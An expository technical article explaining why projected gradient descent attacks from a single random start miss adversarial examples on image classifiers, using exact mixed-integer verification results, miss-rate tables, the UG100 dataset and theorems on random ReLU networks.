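# Why gradient attacks from a single starting point miss adversarial examples

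## What a single-start attack does and what counts as a miss

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. In images, the difference can be too small for a person to notice. To measure how well a classifier resists such changes, researchers usually run a gradient attack on each input in a test set. The attack uses the slope of the classifier's error measure to search for a small change that makes the classifier fail. Researchers then report the share of inputs for which the attack found no such change. This share depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Exact solvers, which are far slower, sometimes find an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, and this happens more often when the attack ran only once, from one starting point.

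### Scores, margins and the allowed ball

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel or colour channel and usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a score for every class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x with true class y, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_c(x), with the maximum over all classes c other than y

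The margin is the score a classifier gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. If a classifier of handwritten digits gives an image of an eight a score of 6.1 for "eight", 4.9 for "two" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

The perturbation budget ε limits how far an attack may move the input. The most common limit for images allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than ε. The size of the largest change to any coordinate is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. The allowed ball is the set of all valid inputs within ε of the original in this norm, where valid means that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the ball is a box with flat sides and corners. An adversarial example is a point with negative margin in the allowed ball of an input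 that the classifier gets right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that some papers drop this last condition and also count inputs that were wrong from the start.

The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is its minimal perturbation, δ̂. An input is vulnerable at budget ε when δ̂ is at most ε. Since δ̂ is a property of the classifier and the input, the choice of attack changes neither δ̂ nor whether the input is vulnerable at a given ε.

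### One run of projected gradient descent

The standard attack within a fixed ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for both testing and training robust networks. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. One run goes like this:

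1. Choose a starting point x₀ in the allowed ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how fast the loss rises or falls as each coordinate grows.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every coordinate by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed ball. For an ℓ∞ ball this means resetting any coordinate that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
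5. Check whether the classifier now errs. If not, return to step 2, until the steps run out.

In one line, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

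Take an input with two coordinates, x = (0.50, 0.95), a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05. The allowed ball runs from 0.40 to 0.60 in the first coordinate and from 0.85 to 1.00 in the second, since 1.05 is not a valid value. Suppose there are two classes, and the margin at a point (a, b) is b − 2a + 0.30. At x it is 0.25. The attack starts at (0.56, 0.90), where the margin is 0.08 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about (0.96, −0.48). The signs are +1 and −1, so the step leads to (0.61, 0.85). The first coordinate is now outside the ball, so the projection resets it to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.85) the margin is −0.05, so the attack has found an adversarial example after one step. The nearest adversarial example is slightly closer to x. Raising the first coordinate by t and lowering the second by t reduces the margin by 3t, so δ̂ is 0.25/3, or about 0.083.

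The attack could hardly fail in this example because the margin has the same slope everywhere, so every start leads to the same corner given enough steps. The slope of a neural network's margin varies from point to point, so runs from different starts can have different signs in step 3 and end at different points.

With more than two classes, a higher cross-entropy loss also doesn't always mean a lower margin. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The classifier is right, and the loss is 0.92. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy may therefore select the first point over the second. Some attacks instead maximize the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the true-class score, which is equivalent to minimizing the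 margin.

Step 5 also leaves open which point the attack returns. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, that many implementations return only the last point of the run. That point may not be the best one the run visited.

### Where the run starts, and how many runs there are

The simplest starting point is the original input. If the classifier has no randomness of its own, the attack is then deterministic, so a second run repeats the first. The alternative is a point drawn at random from the allowed ball, usually with each coordinate uniform over its permitted range. Carlini and colleagues describe the Basic Iterative Method, which predates PGD, as nearly identical to it apart from PGD's random start, and they advise against counting the two as separate tests of a defence.

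A single-start attack is one run from one starting point of either kind. A restart is a further run from a new random point, and an attack with restarts succeeds if any of its runs succeeds. Published tables sometimes use "restarts" for the total number of runs. Mądry and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Their adversarially trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against one such run and 90.4% against twenty. Forty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.4. That is enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre, but crossing from one side to the other takes 0.6 where the valid range does not shorten the distance. A run that starts near the side opposite an adversarial example may therefore run out of steps before reaching it.

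Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starting points at least once to see whether they change the result, and report that earlier work found that using ten or more was effective. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack, however, runs its cross-entropy version of PGD without restarts and relies on the other attacks to succeed on different inputs.

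### What an attack proves and what a complete verifier proves

A successful attack proves that the original input is vulnerable, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the input the attack returned. When an attack fails, it has checked only a few dozen or a few hundred points in an enormous box and found no errors. The box may contain no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. Failure after a long and varied search is better evidence that none exists than failure after one short run, but neither is proof.

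A complete verifier settles both cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one for networks whose layers are piecewise linear. Most units in such a network are ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged (on) and replace a negative one with zero (off). If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the search for an error is easy. The verifier therefore gives a yes-or-no variable to every unit that might switch within the allowed ball, and writes the question "is there a valid input in this ball where another class outscores the true one?" as linear constraints on these variables and the pixels. A general-purpose solver works through the combinations, discarding whole groups of them when bounds show that none can contain an error. It ends with either an adversarial example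 or a proof that none exists.

Complete verifiers can be slow. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds on any one input, which left about 16% of the test set undecided for one network with a single hidden layer of 500 units. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they check a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. If that set contains no error, the input is robust. If it does contain one, the input may still be robust, because the error may be an output the network can't produce. An incomplete verifier can therefore prove robustness but not vulnerability, the opposite of an attack.

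With a complete verifier as referee, an attack on a correctly classified input has three possible results:

| | The attack returns an adversarial example | The attack returns none |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable (δ̂ ≤ ε)** | found | missed |
| **Not vulnerable (δ̂ > ε)** | cannot happen | robust |

Without the verifier, the two entries in the right-hand column look the same. Gowal and colleagues give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They took an image of an eight from the MNIST test set and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and ran PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst input PGD found as an eight. A complete solver then found another input within the same limit that the network classified as a two. They note that if they had relied on PGD alone,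 they could have wrongly concluded that the network was robust on that image.

### How misses inflate robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unmodified and under every allowed change. An evaluation that relies on an attack measures the share that the classifier labels correctly and the attack fails to break, so it counts each miss as a success for the classifier.

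Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test inputs right before any attack. A single-start attack at budget ε finds adversarial examples for 30 of the 95, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 65%. A complete verifier then checks the remaining 65 inputs, finds adversarial examples for 10, and proves that the other 55 have none. True robust accuracy is therefore 55%, 10 points lower than reported.

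The ten misses are 10% of the test set, about 15% of the 65 inputs that survived the attack, and 25% of the 40 vulnerable inputs. Only the last figure measures how good the attack is. If the verifier had found adversarial examples for 9 of the 65 survivors, proved 52 robust and run out of time on the other 4, the true robust accuracy would be between 52% and 56%.

An attack that checks its results reports only real adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. Comparisons between classifiers can still be wrong, because the attack may miss more examples on one classifier than on another. Suppose one network has a reported robust accuracy of 65% and a second has 60%. If the true figure is 58% for the second and lower for the first, the second network is more robust but ranks five points below the first.

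Gaps of this size also occur in practice. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues measured an error rate of 39.22% with PGD and 48.98% with their verifier. Both figures include the digits that the network got wrong without any attack. For larger networks, where exact answers are rarely available, misses usually come to light when a later attack breaks more inputs. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) tested 45 leading defences from a public leaderboard with automatically assembled combinations of attacks. In 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than the best evaluation then known, though these lower figures are still only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

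Results from several runs or attacks have to be combined input by input. If two runs each break 30 of the 95 inputs and 27 of those are the same, together they break 33, so the robust accuracy is 62% rather than the 65% that either run gives alone. Carlini and colleagues ask for this per-input count because the strongest single attack may still fail on inputs that a weaker one breaks.

### Fixed-budget and minimal-norm attacks

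PGD checks whether there is an error within ε of the original input. Cinà and colleagues class it as a fixed-budget attack, meaning one that looks for the worst error inside a given ball. Minimal-norm attacks have no such limit. They look for the error nearest to the original input and return a distance. Both families trade off the loss against the size of the change. A fixed-budget attack caps the size and tries to raise the loss, while a minimal-norm attack needs only an error and tries to find one with the smallest change. Researchers therefore usually report a success rate at ε for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median distance for minimal-norm attacks.

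*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, a minimal-norm attack. By default, FAB is deterministic and starts at the original input. It can also use random restarts. Once it has found an adversarial example, it draws new starts half as far from the original input as the closest example so far, so the starts move closer to the input as the attack improves.

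A minimal-norm attack can fail by returning an adversarial example that is not the nearest one. The distance to that example is then larger than δ̂. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the budget. If the nearest error is at distance 0.098 and the attack finds one at 0.104, the attack misses at a budget of 0.100 but succeeds at 0.110.

A minimal-norm attack can also give a success rate, by counting the inputs whose distance is at most ε, and a single set of runs covers every budget. PGD can also give a distance, if one repeats it with smaller and larger balls and keeps the smallest budget at which it succeeds. This search works well. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was designed for fixed budgets, but with such a search it scored 97.5 out of 100 in AttackBench's ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A score of 100 means matching the smallest perturbation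 that any attack in the benchmark found for each input, which may be larger than δ̂. A complete verifier can run the same search, halving the interval each time, and close in on δ̂ itself, because its answer at each budget is certain and an error in a small ball is also in every larger one. PGD may miss an error at any step, so its search gives only an upper bound on δ̂.

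## How success falls as the minimal perturbation grows

Tjeng and colleagues examined how the success of PGD with one random start depends on δ̂, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. They computed δ̂ exactly using a complete verifier that rewrites the network as a mixed-integer program. They found that PGD usually succeeds when δ̂ is small but fails far more often when δ̂ is almost as large as the perturbation budget.

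### Turning a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network already fits this form, because each layer begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The exceptions are the ReLUs, which each turn a number z into h = max(0, z).

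Suppose that z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u throughout the allowed ball. A unit is stable if u is zero or less, so that it is always off, or if l is zero or more, so that it is always on. Only the remaining, unstable units need a yes-or-no variable a, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. Tjeng and colleagues tie it to z and h with four constraints:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u · a
h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

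The first and third constraints force h = 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force h = z when a = 1.

A toy network has one pixel, x, and one ReLU, which receives z = 10x − 5.5 and outputs h. The margin is 0.2 − h. At the original pixel value of 0.50, z is −0.5, so the unit is off and the margin is 0.2. With a perturbation budget of 0.04, z stays between −0.9 and −0.1, so the unit stays off, the margin doesn't change, and the input is robust. With a budget of 0.10, z ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the unit is unstable and needs its own variable.

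Tight bounds also help with units that remain unstable. To avoid trying every combination of on and off, a solver first lets each on/off variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is quick to solve. As with an incomplete verifier, finding no error in this relaxed problem proves that the input is robust. If it does contain an error, the solver picks one of the variables, fixes it at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, and repeats the process on both.

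In the toy network with a budget of 0.06, z lies between −1.1 and 0.1. Under these bounds h can't exceed 0.1 even in the relaxed problem, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the solver can stop immediately. With bounds of −5.5 and 4.5, which hold for every valid pixel value, the relaxed problem would allow a = 0.56 and h = 2.52 at z = 0.1, giving a margin of −2.32. The solver would then have to split the problem to rule out an error that the network can't make. One extra split takes little computation, but the number of cases can double with every unstable unit.

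Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds in two ways. Interval arithmetic adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each weighted sum z, which is fast but gives loose bounds in the deeper layers. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer, so they use it only where interval arithmetic can't determine the sign of z. They also drop any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

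For one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, only about 121 ReLUs per image remained possibly unstable, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Computing the bounds over all valid images instead of the allowed ball raised the average to 58 seconds. Replacing the bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised it to 4,598 seconds, and the solver still ran out of time on 3% of the images.

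### How the solver arrives at δ̂

To check a fixed budget, the program includes a constraint that keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. To find δ̂, it instead minimizes a variable distance d, subject to d ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and d ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j, where x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. It also requires x′ to be a valid image that the network gets wrong. The inequalities keep d at least as large as the biggest change to any pixel, so at the minimum d equals that change.

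In the toy network, the case a = 0 has no solution because the margin stays at 0.2. In the case a = 1, the margin is 0.2 − (10x′ − 5.5), which reaches zero at x′ = 0.57. The nearest errors therefore begin at a distance of δ̂ = 0.07.

On a real network, the solver tracks the distance to the closest error it has found and a distance below which it has ruled out errors. When the two distances are equal, their shared value is δ̂. If the solver runs out of time first, δ̂ could be anywhere between them.

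The choice of solver matters because an exact search that runs out of time can find fewer adversarial examples than a gradient attack. On the MNIST network above, Tjeng and colleagues resolved every test image with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and found that 4.38% were either already misclassified or vulnerable. With GLPK, a free solver, they ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and could demonstrate an error on only 3.50%, compared with 4.11% for PGD.

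### Success rates by distance

Tjeng and colleagues studied misses on four MNIST networks with the same architecture. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 100 units. All four were trained with a method from Kolter and Wong that computes an upper bound on the worst loss in the allowed ball and trains the network to lower that bound. Each network was trained for a different budget (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4).

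The researchers ran PGD once on each vulnerable input, starting from a random point in the allowed ball. They then sorted the inputs by δ̂ into bins 0.01 wide. A bin's success rate is the share of its inputs on which PGD found an adversarial example. This measure is coarser than estimating, for each input, the chance p that a random start leads to an adversarial example, which would have been ideal but would have taken many runs per input.

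On all four networks, PGD was very successful when the minimal perturbation δ̂ was small, but its success rate fell sharply as δ̂ approached the budget ε. The researchers had expected some decline, because a smaller δ̂ should leave more of the ball within reach of an error. Because the decline was so sharp, they suggested that someone could train a network to look robust under PGD by placing its adversarial examples just inside the budget.

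At equal δ̂, PGD succeeded more often on the network trained for the smaller budget, provided that δ̂ was well below that budget. For inputs with δ̂ around 0.03, for example, it succeeded more often on the network trained for 0.2 than on the one trained for 0.4. The condition is necessary because success falls near ε, and an input with δ̂ = 0.19 is almost at the first network's budget but less than halfway to the second's.

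This last result is a little surprising because, for a fixed network, a larger ball contains every adversarial example that a smaller one does, and possibly more, which might make the attack easier. A larger ball also contains starting points that are further from the nearest error, which could make it harder. But the four networks had different weights as well as different budgets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ball from that of training. Attacking each network at all four budgets would help to separate them. The networks also had different sources, since the one for 0.1 was Kolter and Wong's published network, while Tjeng and colleagues trained the other three, once each.

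The success rate of a bin doesn't determine the success probability of each input in it. Suppose PGD succeeds on 60% of the inputs in a bin. Each input might have a success probability of 0.6 per run, or 60% of them might have a probability of 1 and the rest 0. One run per input gives the same expected result in both cases, but further starts would succeed on nearly all of the missed inputs in the first case and none in the second.

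Some of the bins must be small. The error rates for the network trained for 0.1 imply about 249 vulnerable inputs, or an average of 25 in each of its ten bins. If the true success rate in a bin of 25 is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring bins could therefore easily be due to chance, but a sharp fall on all four networks is much harder to explain that way.

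### Misses over the whole test set

Tjeng and colleagues also report overall error rates for these networks under PGD and under exact verification. Their verifier settled every image in the MNIST test set for all four networks, so the comparison has no undecided cases. The table below lists their error rates, and its last three columns are our calculations from those rates for 10,000 test images.

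| Budget ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable inputs | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

The number of vulnerable inputs is the exact error minus the error without attack, so it excludes digits the network already got wrong.

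Tjeng and colleagues do not state how many starts or steps they used for PGD when measuring these error rates. If they used one random start, as in their study of distances, the share missed is an average over the bins. If they used several, a single start would probably have missed more.

The share missed depends on how many vulnerable inputs fall in each bin as well as on the success rates:

share missed = Σ w_b · (1 − s_b)

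Here w_b is the fraction of vulnerable inputs in bin b and s_b is the success rate in that bin. Suppose PGD succeeds on 95% of inputs with small δ̂ and on 50% of those near the budget. If a fifth of the vulnerable inputs are near the budget, PGD misses 14% overall. If half of them are, it misses 27.5%, even though its success rate at each distance hasn't changed. The rise from 11% to 43% could therefore come from lower success at equal δ̂, from a larger proportion of inputs near the budget, or from both, and the overall error rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

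### Do other networks show the same pattern?

The same subtraction works for other networks where the solver finished or nearly finished. Tjeng and colleagues tested a larger convolutional network at two budgets. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used the same verifier on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units at all four budgets. The networks in both cases learned by the Kolter and Wong method, with a separate network for each budget. The shares of vulnerable inputs that PGD missed, again calculated from the published error rates, are:

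| Budget ε | Small convolutional network (Tjeng and colleagues) | Larger convolutional network (Tjeng and colleagues) | Two hidden layers (Salman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7–8% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 18% | not tested | 12% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 34% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 43% | not tested | 9% |

The share that PGD misses rises with the budget on both convolutional networks, more steeply on the larger one, but hardly changes on the network with two hidden layers. The networks in the last column classified poorly at the larger budgets. The one at 0.4 got 68% of the test digits wrong without any attack, which left few inputs to test. These figures do not directly measure the fall in success near ε, because neither group reports success rates by distance for these networks.

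PGD missed a similar share of vulnerable inputs for two CIFAR-10 networks, which classify colour photographs. The error rates that Tjeng and colleagues report imply that it missed 15% to 18% at a budget of 2/255, and 18% to 23% at 8/255. These are ranges because the solver did not determine whether a few images were vulnerable.

Undecided images become a much bigger problem when training doesn't make a network easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues also trained the small convolutional architecture on PGD's adversarial examples instead of using the Kolter and Wong method. At a budget of 0.1, the average number of possibly unstable ReLUs rose from 121 to 546, and the average solving time rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. The solver left 3% of the test set undecided, and PGD had found no adversarial example for any of those images. PGD therefore missed between about 3% of the vulnerable inputs, if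 all the undecided images are robust, and about 50%, if all of them are vulnerable.

Salman and colleagues had the same difficulty with ordinary training. At a budget of 0.05, PGD raised one such network's error rate to 53.37%. The solver, with up to an hour per image, didn't raise it further, but it left about 41% of the test set undecided, so its agreement with PGD is weak evidence that PGD missed nothing. Precise miss rates therefore come mostly from small networks whose training made them easy to verify, and these rates may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

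### Exact distances in UG100

A later dataset, UG100, contains exact distances for networks trained in a wider range of ways. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks and then the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used three architectures for each image set and trained each one in three ways: normally, on PGD's adversarial examples, and on those examples with an added penalty that keeps more ReLUs stable. They published the adversarial examples from both the attacks and the verifier in UG100.

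The work took around 45,000 hours of processor time, even though the largest of these networks had only about 80,000 parameters. The solver had up to two hours for its main run on each image, but it still failed to determine δ̂ in about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. On one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded for only 56% of the images. Marro and Lombardi left the unsolved cases out of their analysis, and those cases may not be typical. Tjeng and colleagues found that more ReLUs become unstable as the ball grows, so inputs with a large δ̂ may be harder to solve and more likely to be missing.

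Marro and Lombardi measured how far each attack's closest adversarial example was from the original input and compared that distance with δ̂. Even with 5,000 steps per run and a search over many budgets, PGD's distances were about 11% too large on average for MNIST and 19% too large for CIFAR-10. Taking the closest example from any of the seven attacks reduced these figures to about 4% and 2%. PGD therefore often missed closer adversarial examples, even with far more computation than a single run normally gets.

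The dataset also offers some evidence that adversarial training itself makes the nearest error harder to find. For all six architectures, the seven attacks together overshot δ̂ by a larger percentage on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one. On one MNIST architecture, the average overshoot rose from 4.5% to 8.8% with adversarial training. These attacks searched for the closest error instead of working within one fixed ball, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. Adversarial training may therefore account for part of the gap that Tjeng and colleagues saw between their networks at equal δ̂. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the distances found by several attacks, not the success rate of PGD from one start.

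No one appears to have repeated the original measurement, with one random start per input and success rates by δ̂, on other networks. UG100's data could be used to approximate it, by sorting the inputs by their exact distance and counting how often PGD's closest example falls within a chosen budget. But those examples come from a long search over many budgets, so the count would probably show fewer misses than a single run. A proper repeat would require running PGD again on these networks, once per input at a fixed budget, and comparing the results with UG100's exact distances.

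## Basins of attraction and why small perturbations are easier to find

Tjeng and colleagues use basins of attraction to explain why PGD succeeds less often as δ̂ grows. They write that PGD finds an adversarial example if and only if it starts in the basin of one, which is true by definition. When δ̂ is small, they expect adversarial examples, and therefore their basins, to cover more of the allowed ball. The idea that basins shrink as δ̂ grows is an empirical claim about networks, and it is false for the simplest classifiers.

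### The basin of a particular attack

In mathematics, the basin of attraction of a resting point is the set of starting points from which a process ends up there. For PGD, the definition has to include the attack's settings. Suppose we fix the classifier, the input, the budget, the loss, the step size and the number of steps T. If the classifier has no randomness of its own, the starting point x₀ then determines the whole run. The basin B is the set of starting points from which the run succeeds:

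B = { x₀ in the allowed ball : the run from x₀ visits a point with negative margin within T steps }

The per-start success probability p is the basin's share of the ball:

p = volume of B / volume of the allowed ball

A run usually would not stop on its own at an adversarial example, because the loss can keep rising after the run enters a region of errors. B is therefore the set of starting points that lead to any error in the ball, rather than to one particular error.

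B also changes with the settings. Extra steps can only enlarge it. It shrinks if the attack returns only its last point, because some runs reach an error and then leave it. How the start is drawn also matters. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of PGD's paths, moves each coordinate of the starting point by a random amount between −ε and ε, then resets invalid values to the nearest valid one. A black pixel, which can only get brighter, therefore stays exactly black in half of all starts. With such starts, p is still the chance of landing in B but no longer B's share of the volume.

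The basin is the set of starting points from which PGD succeeds, so by definition PGD fails from any point outside it. If 20 of 100 random starts lead to an error, we can estimate that the basin covers about 20% of the ball, but this doesn't explain why it covers 20% and not 90%.

### How much of the ball is adversarial

Tjeng and colleagues' intuition about volume does give a correct lower bound on p. A run that starts on an adversarial example has already succeeded, so every adversarial example in the ball belongs to B, and p is at least the share of the ball that is adversarial. But p can be far larger than this share, as the example of a linear classifier shows.

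Take two classes and a margin of m(x) = w · x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and w · x is the weighted sum of the coordinates. To keep the formulas short, ignore the limits on valid pixel values, so that every coordinate can move by up to ε in either direction. If every coordinate moves by t in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by t · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No other change of at most t per coordinate lowers it further. The margin therefore reaches zero at

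δ̂ = m(x) / ‖w‖₁

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, every start leads to the same corner. With a step size of α, this takes at most 2ε/α steps, rounded up, because no coordinate has to move more than 2ε. The margin at that corner is (δ̂ − ε) · ‖w‖₁, which is negative whenever δ̂ is smaller than ε. So p is 1 whether δ̂ is 1% or 99% of the budget.

The adversarial share of the ball behaves very differently. At a random point in the ball, each coordinate has moved by a random amount with mean zero and variance ε²/3. The margin has then changed by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If many coordinates contribute, this change roughly follows a normal distribution. The point is adversarial if the margin has dropped by more than δ̂ · ‖w‖₁, and the probability of this is about

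Φ( −√3 · (δ̂/ε) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all 784 weights are the same size, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √784, or 28, and the formula gives:

| δ̂/ε | Random points that are adversarial | Random starts from which PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 0.10 | about 6 in 10 million | 100% |

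In the last row, random sampling would need more than 1.5 million points, on average, to hit one error, while PGD would reach an error from every one of them. Random changes to 784 pixels mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, but PGD's changes all push the margin in the same direction.

Equal weights are the extreme case. If only one weight is nonzero, only one coordinate matters, and 45% of the ball is adversarial at δ̂/ε = 0.10. Most weight vectors are much closer to the equal case. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, show that for a weight vector in a random direction, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ approaches about 0.8√d as the number of coordinates d grows. For 784 coordinates this is about 22, so about 5 in 100,000 random points are adversarial at δ̂/ε = 0.10.

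Their main theorem compares δ̂ with the amount of random noise that changes the label with some small fixed probability. For ℓ∞ noise on a linear classifier, their ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ up to constant factors. With 784 equal weights, the ball's radius must be about 21 times δ̂ before 1% of random points in it are adversarial. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already established a factor of √d for changes measured by Euclidean length. Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, near the original input, lies between two parallel planes that are close together. They also report that the predictions hold for deep image classifiers.

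If the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues behave at all like this, adversarial volume has little to do with PGD's success on them. On the network trained for a budget of 0.1, every 0.01-wide bin except the first held inputs whose δ̂ was at least a tenth of the budget. If the boundary near those inputs were nearly flat, almost none of the ball around them would be adversarial.

Volume also cannot explain why, at equal δ̂, PGD succeeded more often on networks trained for smaller budgets. For a linear classifier with equal weights and δ̂ = 0.03, the adversarial share of the ball's volume is less than one in a trillion at a budget of 0.2 and about 1 in 7,000 at a budget of 0.4. If success depended on this share, PGD should have succeeded more often at the larger budget.

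An attack on the linear classifier does miss errors if it takes too few steps. With a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, a run from a random point moves two thirds of the coordinates to the edge they are heading for and leaves the rest 0.1 short on average. The average coordinate therefore ends 0.267 from its original value. With 784 equal weights, the run almost always succeeds if δ̂ is below 0.26 and almost never if it is above 0.275. The success rate falls sharply just below the budget even though the classifier has no curvature. A run from the original input would find all of these errors.

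Tjeng and colleagues don't give these settings for their study of distances, so too few steps could have contributed to the fall in success they saw. The effect should be weaker on MNIST than in this calculation, because most pixels are black. A black pixel can only get brighter, so it starts at most ε from the upper edge of its allowed range. With enough steps, any fall in success on a two-class problem must come from curvature in the margin.

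### One gradient step on a random network

Several theorems show that neural networks with random weights are nearly linear over short distances, and that this is why gradient methods find errors on them. The theorems all concern networks with a single output, whose sign is the predicted class, and use Euclidean distance.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that following the gradient from the original input x finds a small adversarial perturbation with high probability in ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. The gradient is followed continuously, as PGD would with infinitely small steps and no limit on the perturbation's size. The output changes sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. For an image with 784 pixels, ‖x‖/√d is about 4% of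 the length of x.

Their proof shows that a path following the gradient cannot get stuck near the input. If the input is scaled to length √d, the output is very unlikely to be larger than √(ln d). Within a constant times √(ln d) of the input, too few ReLUs switch off to flatten the network, so the gradient is never shorter than some fixed constant. The path therefore changes the output at a guaranteed rate while it stays in this region, which is large enough for the output to change sign.

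Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough to change the sign of the output on random networks with one hidden layer. When the input has length √d, both the output f(x) and the length of the gradient are typically around 1. If the network's units are smooth, the gradient changes by only about r/√d over a distance r, up to logarithmic factors. If a step would take a linear function from f(x) to −f(x), and the gradient changes by less than half its length throughout the step, the real output must change sign too. ReLU networks have sharp bends, so the proof for them instead relies on few units switching over short distances.

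Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The conditions differ:

| | Random network | Method | Main condition on the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed number of layers | following the gradient in very small steps | each layer much narrower than the one before |
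| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | one gradient step | width less than exponential in d and, for ReLU, somewhat more than d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed number of layers | one gradient step | narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest |

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions. Some restriction on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues also show that when the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

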